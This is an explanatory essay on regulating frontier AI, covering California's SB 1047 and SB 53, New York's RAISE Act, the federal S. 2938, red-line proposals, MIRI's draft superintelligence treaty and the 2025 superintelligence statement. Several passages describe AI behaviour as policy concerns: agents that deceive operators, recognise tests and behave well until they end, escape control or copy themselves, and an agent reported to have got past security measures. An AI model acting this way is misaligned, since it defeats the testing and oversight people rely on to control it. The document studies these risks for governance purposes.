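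Newsom's point about context applies better to a system that screens job applicants than to one that might help make a weapon, because a chatbot can give a dangerous answer to somebody at home, which few people would call a high-risk environment. His point about smaller models is stronger. But a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 FLOP threshold and no ban on releasing dangerous models. That suggests the size threshold was not the decisive problem, although Newsom never mentions the release ban in his veto message.

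### New York's RAISE Act

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, which passed both houses on 12 June 2025, also forbade a large developer to deploy a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Unlike in California, the attorney general did not have to show that the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat.

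Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. City & State New York (2025) reported that she had opened the negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53. Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* noted that this text had no ban on releasing dangerous models. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended version, dated 27 March 2026, removed the ban. Because the original text took effect 90 days after it became law, the ban may have been in force for about a week.

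In her approval message, Hochul complained that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025). Industry lobbyists had argued that state laws should be uniform, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Hochul's complaint is fair when applied to "unreasonable risk", but legislators could have addressed it by defining the term. The push for uniformity better explains why the release ban was deleted, since California had no such ban. Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, still considered the outcome a win that had "raised the floor" for AI safety laws. The sponsors did secure faster incident reporting than California requires.

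The final law, which applies from January 2027, still contains a conditional prohibition. According to the New York State Senate's text, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays a share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts. Any company can meet these conditions, however dangerous its model is. The law also requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

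### A federal test that nobody can fail

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, would have the Department of Energy test models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill in September 2025. The department would try to defeat each model's safeguards and gather data on how likely the model was to escape control, help an adversary make weapons or deceive its operators. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model parameters on request. A developer that did not cooperate could not release its model and would be fined at least $1 million a day, whereas New York's fines have a maximum of $3 million per violation.

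S. 2938 does not set a level of risk above which a model is forbidden. If the department found that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, it would send the developer a formal report on the risks and develop recommended containment measures. It would have no power to stop the release, and the developer could release the model the next day, because the ban covers only developers that do not take part in the evaluation.

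The senators meant the testing to prepare for stronger measures. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, including any licensing requirements. It would also draw up options, including nationalisation, for preventing or managing superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, can match or exceed humans in most domains, and could modify itself in ways that get round human control. Most definitions set a higher standard of ability than matching humans, but the condition about self-modification narrows the bill's definition.

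In June 2026 the bill was still in committee with two cosponsors, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that a much broader draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn would create the same testing programme. The copy from her office puts the programme under the heading "Risk-based framework for AI systems". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported in September that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on an AI bill, but News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described Congress as unlikely to act on the larger dangers before the November elections.

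Unlike S. 2938, a House bill of July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order would come after the danger had appeared, so it would not replace a decision before release.

### Agents that nobody can test safely

All of these bills depend on tests being able to reveal how dangerous a model is. Cohen and colleagues, who include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, deny that tests can do this for what they call long-term planning agents, which choose each action by predicting how well it will serve a goal over a long period.

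Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable agents trained to maximise a reward, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting, so that regulators could find out about a project before it produced an agent. Such an agent can secure the most reward over time if it controls the reward itself and nobody can interfere, so it has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control when it gets the chance. It may also recognise a test and behave well until the test is over. Testing it with a real opportunity to take control would itself be dangerous.

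This is close to an outright ban, because good test results would not exempt a developer. The proposal rests on the argument that good results from such an agent are not evidence of safety. Less capable agents and capable systems that do not plan in this way would remain legal.

Someone would still have to decide how capable is too capable before the agent existed. Training compute is an obvious measure, but *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, argues that compute thresholds are not enough and that regulators should look at the sequences of actions an agent carries out on its own. Those sequences are probably closer to the source of the danger, but observing them means running the agent, which Cohen and colleagues want to avoid. "Long-term" would also need a definition, since a company could argue that an agent that works on a software project for a week does not qualify.

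### Red lines

Other proposals start by naming things that AI must never do. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued a statement in Beijing that set five red lines. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. None should take actions that unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. The fifth forbids systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they would cross the other four.

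The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025, during the annual high-level meetings of the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, asked governments to agree on red lines with strong enforcement by the end of 2026. The call let governments choose the lines, though its organisers suggested examples such as AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance and self-replication. Governments had not reached an agreement by early December 2026.

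A red line on a use works much like the bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act. If a treaty forbids governments to let AI launch nuclear weapons, a general who lets it do so has broken the treaty. A red line on a model's behaviour is harder to turn into law, because nobody can fine or prosecute a model. The law has to bind the developer instead, and a penalty after a model has copied itself across the internet may come too late. A government that takes the line seriously will therefore want evidence before release that the model will not cross it. The Beijing statement likewise puts the burden on developers to show convincingly that their systems will stay within the lines, for example through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs.

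A red line becomes a conditional prohibition when the developer must persuade a regulator that the model is safe in the relevant respect. This reverses the burden of proof in SB 1047, under which California's attorney general would have had to persuade a court that a risk was unreasonable.

How strict such a ban is depends on what evidence the regulator accepts. Suppose a developer runs a model 10,000 times and it never tries to copy itself. By a standard statistical rule, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If customers start a million runs a day, the model could still make up to about 300 attempts a day, and that figure assumes it behaves in use as it does in tests. The ban would amount to an ordinary testing duty if the regulator accepted the 10,000 runs, but if the regulator insisted on proof, it would for now cover every model capable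 of copying itself.

The wording of a line matters too. "Able to copy itself" describes a capability, which is much easier to test for than a choice such as "take actions to increase its power", as Hubinger pointed out. But the capability wording is also much broader, because a useful programming assistant may well know how to copy files to another computer. The developer could argue that the model is not able to copy itself as long as its computers are locked down. The regulator would then have to judge the security measures as well as the model, and OpenAI's agent got past some security measures in July 2026.

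American legislators have so far responded to models that deceive their developers mainly by requiring reports and studies. New York's final law requires a developer to report within 72 hours if a model deceives it to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. S. 2938 would have the Energy Department study how likely this kind of deception is, along with other incidents. Neither measure forbids a company to release a model that has deceived it in this way.

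### Model K

SB 1047 would not have applied to Model K, which falls below the compute thresholds of both that bill and SB 53. Model K also falls below SB 1047's minimum cost of $100 million. Running ten thousand chips for five weeks takes a little over 8 million chip-hours, which would cost about $17 million to $25 million at $2 to $3 an hour. From 2027 a state agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but the bill itself fixed the minimum cost, so it still would not have covered Model K.

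The answer changes if the developer made Model K by further training a larger model that the bill already covered. Using 3×10^25 FLOP at a cost above $10 million would then have been just enough for the bill to cover Model K too. Developers of two models with the same abilities and the same 1 in 1,000 annual risk could therefore have had different legal duties. This somewhat supports Newsom's complaint about judging danger by size.

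Suppose the developer trains a version ten times larger for $200 million, and again estimates the risk at 1 in 1,000 a year. SB 1047 would have covered this model, and the developer would have decided first whether the risk was unreasonable. It could have pointed to its filters, to the similar models its rivals sell, and to the test in which novices completed only 35 percent of the steps. The attorney general could have answered that a careful expert might put the risk at 1 in 100. A court would have had to decide, and if it had agreed with the attorney general, it could have ordered the company to withdraw the model. A first violation could have brought a fine of up to $20 million, but only if there was actual harm or an imminent threat. The attorney general could also have claimed damages.

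## What would a treaty ban on superintelligence prohibit, and how would it be enforced?

Under SB 1047, a court in California could have ordered a company to withdraw a dangerous model, but it would have had no power over a laboratory in Beijing. People who think one superintelligent system, built anywhere, could kill everyone therefore want a treaty. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. The draft would forbid almost all training runs above 10^24 FLOP, put most of the world's AI chips under inspection, outlaw research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, and let its members use force against anyone who tried to build superintelligence. MIRI accepts that governments are not yet willing to sign it.

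### Earlier drafts and a milder alternative

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed an early version of such a treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to show that they followed safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. Above 10^24 FLOP, states would ban the development, possession and use of AI systems, including by their own armed forces. The treaty leaves most of the enforcement for later. States would report their own large concentrations of chips and negotiate in good faith over an agency to check them. The agency could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), proposed that the United States and Britain cap training at home first and then extend the limit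 worldwide.

*A Narrow Path*, published in 2024 by Miotti's campaign group ControlAI, called for countries to adopt laws preventing anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Countries would then build international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between states.

MIRI's first draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would have created an international agency under a council of 15 countries that decided most matters by majority vote. The version that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 instead gives control to the United States and China, each with a veto. MIRI's *Summary* explains that these two countries lead the world in AI by a substantial margin. The change probably makes the treaty more acceptable to their governments but less acceptable to other countries.

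A treaty could also use a compute threshold without banning anything above it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes that developers who cross the threshold be required to undergo audits of their models, security and risk management. Cloud companies would have to know their customers and report how much compute each one used. These are risk-based obligations on an international scale. The proposal needs much of the same chip monitoring as the MIRI draft, but a developer that passed the audits could keep training larger models.

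### What the MIRI draft forbids

Article I commits each member not to develop superintelligence or permit activities that "materially advance" towards it. Members must also help one another stop outsiders from building it, or at least not obstruct those efforts. Only members may own AI chips or chip factories that could contribute to superintelligence, which gives reluctant countries a reason to join.

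Article II contains the definitions, and Article III creates two bodies. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, decides by consensus. A technical body runs the inspections and proposes changes to the limits. Its director can change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

The training limits are in Article IV.

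| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| New model, 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with advance approval and monitoring |
| New model, above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |

The draft prohibits a run in the monitored range unless the developer shows the technical body its code and data, uses only methods on an approved list, and gets written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector who are present at the site. The technical body can also exempt activities it considers safe, such as work on self-driving cars or medicine, even above 10^24 FLOP.

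The separate limit on further training applies to models that already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. A treaty cannot realistically stop people from using downloaded copies, but it can ban substantial improvements to them.

### Why limit computing and research?

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody could safely test whether a system met that definition, the draft adds a presumption that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. An inspector therefore only has to establish how much computing the developer used.

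Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Computing power is easier to control, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make.

The draft restricts research as well as computing because a cap on computing alone would not work for long. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a developer could build a model as capable as Model K within the 10^24 limit after a little over three years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required about sevenfold.

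These limits would restrict a lot of harmless work. The cap is below the 3×10^24 FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3, a model that has been on people's computers since 2024 without causing a catastrophe. A public broadcaster that wanted to train a large translation model would need an exemption, as would a hospital group that wanted to give an existing chatbot more than 10^23 FLOP of medical training. An engineer who found a way to train general-purpose models with a tenth of the electricity could be breaking the law, because the same discovery would make a secret project easier to hide.

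MIRI accepts the loss of some useful models because it does not know how much compute makes a model dangerous, and it thinks a limit set too high might lead to human extinction. This argument is reasonable if superintelligence is likely to be lethal and could plausibly arrive unexpectedly. But it gives no obvious point at which to stop lowering the limit, since the same reasoning would support a cap of 10^23 FLOP.

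### Finding and watching the chips

Article V requires members to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were standard in 2024. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Members must move these clusters into declared facilities within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, unless the clusters are already in a building that inspectors can monitor. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely.

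An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40 percent of that capacity. At that rate, sixteen chips would perform 6.4×10^15 useful operations a second, reaching 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days and 10^24 in about five years. Scher and colleagues assume less precise arithmetic and use of half the chips' capacity, and get about a week for 10^22 and two years for 10^24.

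On either calculation, someone with a small unregistered cluster could quietly pass the lower threshold but would need a very long time to reach the upper one. Registration therefore does little to enforce the lower threshold, which depends on people obeying the law or reporting those who don't. Linking small clusters would be faster, and ten of them could reach 10^24 FLOP in about six months if they lost no efficiency. To prevent this, the draft treats linked chips as one cluster and bans research into training across scattered sites.

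Intelligence agencies can probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips from its size and power use. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether agencies could find one with 1,000 chips, and think that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Most of the chips that matter are in large facilities, but the limit of 16 chips is well below what governments can reliably detect.

New chips would be easier to track than existing ones. Under Article VI, inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a registered facility, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Tracking is easier because a few companies dominate the supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines needed to print them. Members could sell chips to one another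 fairly freely, but sales to non-members would normally be refused.

Under Article VII, inspectors could check what the chips are used for by installing cameras, measuring power use, or rerunning a sample of declared work to see whether the results match. They could also slow the connections between chips to hinder training, because training a large model needs much faster connections than running a finished one. If no method gives enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

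The draft mostly leaves people free to run existing models. Scher and colleagues thought this acceptable because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. That judgement has dated quickly because AI now does a growing share of the leading companies' research. A treaty signed today would probably have to monitor what people use existing models for, which would be far more intrusive than counting chips.

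### Policing research

Article VIII covers better ways of training general-purpose models, more efficient AI chips, and methods that would help someone evade inspection. The technical body would sort this work into research that governments must monitor and research they must ban. Members could not fund, teach or publish the banned kind. Research on a particular application, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal unless it made AI more capable in general.

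Each country would set its own penalties under Article IX. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work, and station auditors in companies that used to develop advanced AI. The number of people involved is manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, and believe that only hundreds are critical to the most advanced models.

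Restrictions on AI research would be difficult to enforce because useful innovations can be developed with very little hardware. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, which is half the number the treaty would let anyone own without registering. Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable.

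Other facts make enforcement easier. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so a secret team would eventually need more chips to find out which of its ideas work at scale. Most researchers would also stop if their work became a crime. Scher informally guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. That guess covers only human researchers, though, and an AI system that can do research can be copied, would not be deterred by the threat of prison, and may run on unmonitored hardware.

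Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance, including rewards for informants, AI tools that review a company's code, and sting operations. Some are not ready to use. Together they might well catch a large research programme, but a small group with one important idea could escape all of them.

### Inspections and the use of force

Under Article X, members may spy on one another's AI programmes and may not hide things from that surveillance. Whistleblowers get protection from retaliation and an offer of asylum for themselves and their families. A member that suspects a secret site can request a challenge inspection. Once the council calls for the inspection, the host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours.

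However, the council must unanimously approve each challenge inspection, so the United States and China can each block inspections on their own territory. Under MIRI's earlier draft, a majority of the 15-member council could have ordered an inspection. A veto would look suspicious, and both countries would still have their satellites and informants, but the draft's strongest inspection tool would be least effective against the two countries most able to build superintelligence.

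Article XI gives a country accused of cheating 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require the country to give up chips, or call for sanctions.

Article XII goes much further, allowing a member to sabotage a project's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centre if there is credible evidence that the project is building superintelligence or about to try. Outside emergencies, the member should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, limit harm to civilians where practical, and leave once the threat has gone. Other members promise not to retaliate.

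These rules also apply to countries that never signed. Scher and colleagues base them on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, and point to the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. But the Charter preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers have long disputed whether it allows a strike against a danger that has not yet appeared. The threat of a strike is also much less believable against a nuclear power, because bombing a data centre in China or the United States could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent.

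MIRI wants rules for attacks because states that feared extinction might attack anyway, and clear rules could make such attacks rarer and more limited. But the rules could also give a government legal cover for attacking a rival on weak evidence. The council reviews each attack afterwards, but it works by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

### How the limits could change or end

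Article XIII lets the technical body test new models to see whether the limits still make sense. Under Article XIV, the council can amend the agreement by consensus without the other members' approval. Those members may make suggestions and attend a review conference every three years.

Under Article XV, the agreement has unlimited duration. A country may leave on 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, a condition taken from nuclear treaties. Before leaving, it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It can still be attacked after it leaves if it tries to build superintelligence.

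The articles set no conditions for lifting the ban. In the accompanying discussion, Scher and colleagues suggest some, including a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), broad agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to develop AI further. They think this could take decades. Since the United States and China can each veto a change, either could keep the ban in force even after everyone else thought the conditions had been met.

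Finke (2026) considers how such a treaty should end in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. None of the older weapons and environmental treaties in the survey sets conditions for ending the whole agreement. Finke considers several possible conditions for an AI treaty, such as approval by an expert council, a period without serious accidents, or tests in which paid attackers fail to get harmful answers from a capable model. All have weaknesses, partly because companies would have a strong incentive to satisfy only the letter of the condition. Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

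A deadlock eventually ends the restrictions under Finke's plan but leaves the ban in place indefinitely under the MIRI draft. A country that wanted to resume the race could therefore do so under Finke's plan by refusing to agree until the restrictions ended. The plans also differ on how much notice a country must give before withdrawing. Finke proposes four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. MIRI proposes a year, to give inspectors time to remove the departing country's chips.

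### The main objections

Under the ban, the world would lose whatever better AI might have done for medicine, science and living standards. Scher and colleagues reply that people would keep today's models and could still build specialised ones. They also argue that a 10 percent chance of extinction, a figure they attribute to many experts, would be intolerable in any other industry. The second argument depends on that figure, because someone who puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 would be giving up a great deal for a small gain in safety.

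*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that a case for the treaty must show not only the danger but also that a treaty is the best way to avoid catastrophe and that it must come now. It finds that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for the last two claims far less fully than for the danger. Scher and colleagues address the timing, arguing that chips are spreading, that secret facilities may follow, and that a dangerous model is much harder to control once it exists. This is a good argument for starting to track chips early, but it gives less support to any particular cap.

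The most familiar objection to a treaty ban is that a country could cheat. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a rival six months behind. If the rival secretly kept developing AI from the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up, because it could no longer copy the leader's new advances. But both countries keep adding chips, so two years into the pause the rival could catch up in less than six months, leaving the leader less time to notice and respond. Deterring cheating therefore takes more monitoring as the pause goes on, until the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to one of the countries. In Gan's example, that happens after 18.9 months.

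| Change to Gan's example | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also carry out verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Fails from the start |

The figures depend on assumed costs and benefits, so they are not a forecast. The mechanism is more important, and it is a problem for a ban that might last decades. The MIRI draft partly addresses this by letting its council limit the yearly production of AI chips.

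A rival proposal relies on being able to undo the progress of a country that cheats. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. As Gan describes it, they make a deal in 2029, let AI reach the level of top human experts, and pause there from 2035. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country could destroy the other's new data centres if the deal collapsed, because the centres would either have built-in kill switches or be located in third countries. The plan's supporters give a covert project less than a 10 percent chance of success. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog replied that China might cheat anyway, since the deal would slow America down even if the secret project failed. This argument leaves out what China would give up by pausing its own open projects, but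 a country that cheats could indeed benefit from the deal without winning the race.

MIRI concedes that its agreement could help authoritarian governments, because it would concentrate chips in a few places and put researchers under surveillance. MIRI argues that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is close, but if it is not, the treaty would create the surveillance for little benefit. The draft would also concentrate power in two governments, which could rewrite the rules for every other member.

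The United States would give up its lead, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. That lead is short. Finke puts it at about seven months, and Scher and colleagues think an American pause without China would gain only about six. A short lead has little value if neither country can control what it builds, though people who expect that problem to be solved in time value it highly. The size of the lead also affects the treaty's chances. Mahmood (2026) argues in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* that arms control has succeeded only between equals. But in Gan's model, equality makes cheating harder to deter, because a rival with as many chips as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Countries may therefore be most willing to sign when they have the least time to respond to a violation.

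### Where governments stood in late 2026

No government had adopted anything close to the MIRI draft by early December 2026. At the UN in September, world leaders called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but said the urgency called for practical solutions. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments not to wait for another warning. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that a bill to ban superintelligence appeared in the US Senate that same week, while technology executives urged the UN to act.

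On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Paris Call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported, and neither the United States nor China signed it. Two weeks later, according to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. Both initiatives are closer to risk-based obligations than to a ban.

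The United States and China, which would run MIRI's council, are the main obstacle to a treaty. Mahmood reports that the United States wants a two-year lead over China before it opens talks, more than three times the lead Finke estimates it has. If that remains American policy, talks could be a long way off.

Technical objections may be less of an obstacle than they used to be. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development of advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. MIRI proposes starting with modest steps, such as secure hotlines, advance notice of large training runs and joint trials of inspection methods. These steps would help with a treaty that required audits as well as one that imposed a ban.

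### Model K

Model K used 3×10^25 FLOP, 30 times the cap in the MIRI draft. On 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, the five-week run would pass the draft's monitoring threshold after about 17 minutes and the cap after about 28 hours. The developer could not hide the project in a small unregistered cluster, because 16 H100s at 40 percent utilisation would need almost 150 years to complete it.

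The training run would still be illegal even if the developer cut its estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 per year to 1 in a million. Only an exemption could make it legal, and the draft's exemptions are meant for activities such as medicine and self-driving cars. Model K is far more general than the systems used for those activities.

If the company had finished Model K before MIRI's draft agreement took effect, it could probably keep selling the model. Its chips would be subject to inspection, and it could use no more than 10^23 FLOP to train the model further, a three-hundredth of the original amount. It could not legally build a larger successor. Miotti and Wasil's treaty would be stricter, since it bans possessing and using systems above its cap as well as developing them.

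## What did the 2025 superintelligence statement ask for, and what happened when lawmakers drafted it?

In a single sentence, the statement that the Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence and set two conditions for ending it. MIRI's draft treaty for such a ban has more than a dozen articles. Within a year of the statement, lawmakers in Washington and London had introduced bills with the same aim. The American bill and the draft behind the British one both leave out the conditions. The American bill also defines superintelligence so much more broadly than the statement does that it might cover models already on sale. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026.

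### The statement clause by clause

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which its preamble defines as systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Few systems would meet that standard. A system that outperformed every living mathematician and programmer but negotiated poorly would not meet it, nor would one that only equalled the best human at every task.

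The proposed ban covers building superintelligence as well as selling it, so a company could not keep one for its own staff. The statement doesn't specify whether "development" starts with the final training run, the weaker models that lead up to it, or the research that makes either possible. MIRI's draft restricts all three. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who signed the statement, interprets it to mean that nobody should take an action that has a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. Under that reading, someone would have to estimate that chance before every large training run, so in practice the ban would begin with a risk assessment.

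The words "not lifted before" make the two conditions necessary but not sufficient for lifting the ban. A government could keep the ban in place after both were met without contradicting the statement.

The first condition is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The words "will be done" refer to what the builders will actually do. Scientists might agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that the leading company would follow it. "Broad" is harder to define. If 800 of 1,000 AI researchers thought superintelligence would be safe, but the 200 dissenters included most of the specialists in AI safety, people could disagree about whether that was a consensus. Climate policy has an intergovernmental panel that reports what scientists agree on, but superintelligence has no equivalent.

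The second condition, "strong public buy-in", leaves open whose support is needed. A superintelligence built in California would affect people in Kenya, who have no vote there. It is also unclear whether a poll, an election or a referendum would establish that support. Since both conditions must hold, either scientists' worries or the public's objections would be enough to keep the ban in place.

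The statement only outlines what the rule governs and how it ends, and it leaves the other five questions from the first section unanswered. It names no penalty and no government or agency to enforce the ban.

### Who signed, and what the poll found

The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed. Evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope on AI, a former president of Ireland, and Prince Harry and Meghan also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

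Mowshowitz counted 32,214 signatures when writing about the launch, and the Center for AI Safety later reported more than 50,000. By July 2026 there were 71,390, more than twice as many as the 2023 pause letter received. About 5,000 of those came from a copy of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō.

The signatories did not all want the same thing, as their comments in the launch press release show. Bengio wrote that learning to design systems that cannot harm people was necessary "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so for him the ban would last until that work was done. The actor Stephen Fry thought superintelligence would by definition be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If he is right, the first condition for lifting the ban can never be met. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called building such machines immoral and "completely unnecessary",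 an objection that no safety research could answer. All three could sign a conditional ban, but lawmakers who wanted to turn it into a statute would have to choose among their positions.

The Institute released a national poll of Americans with the statement. Hardin reported that 64 percent thought developers should not build superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. The poll also found that 73 percent supported robust regulation and only 5 percent backed the existing lack of regulation. The 64 percent result is the most useful because it closely follows the statement's first condition. It also suggests that the second condition was far from being met, since at most 36 percent of Americans were ready to go ahead without such agreement.

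Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, concluded from the 5 percent figure that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not quite support this, because someone who rejects unregulated development may still want the United States to win a regulated race, and others may have no opinion. The Institute is also a campaign group with an interest in the result, though the gap between 64 percent and 5 percent is too large for that interest to explain entirely.

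### The dispute over the statement

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called the statement counterproductive and silly. He argued that it was easy to sign only because it was vague, and that any real policy based on it "would not feel nice to sign". He said that somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible unless countries coordinated, which would require a global organisation with essentially unchecked power. He thought that outcome would be worse. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

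Krishnan's description is inaccurate, because the statement would leave chatbots, medical software and almost all other AI alone. Ball's dilemma is more serious. Mowshowitz answered that building superintelligence at the first opportunity is not a nice policy to sign either, and that people can oppose it without endorsing a world government. He also relays the reply that countries already ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralised power. That is true of asbestos and untested drugs, because a country that bans them protects most of its own people, but it is less true of superintelligence if, as many signatories believe, one system built anywhere could endanger everyone. MIRI's draft, with its two-country council, partly supports Ball's fear, though each country's ability to block the other would considerably limit the council's power.

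Tegmark replied to the complaint about vagueness by arguing that reformers were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had settled the legal meaning of "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. Both points are reasonable. People can fairly state a goal before they have a plan, but a criminal law has to define what it prohibits, and the difficulty of drafting that definition is part of the case against a ban.

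Ball also objected to the requirement to show safety first, because Ball could not see how existing research would continue under it. Ball would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement and had assumed that the authors included the conditions as a compromise to attract people like Ball.

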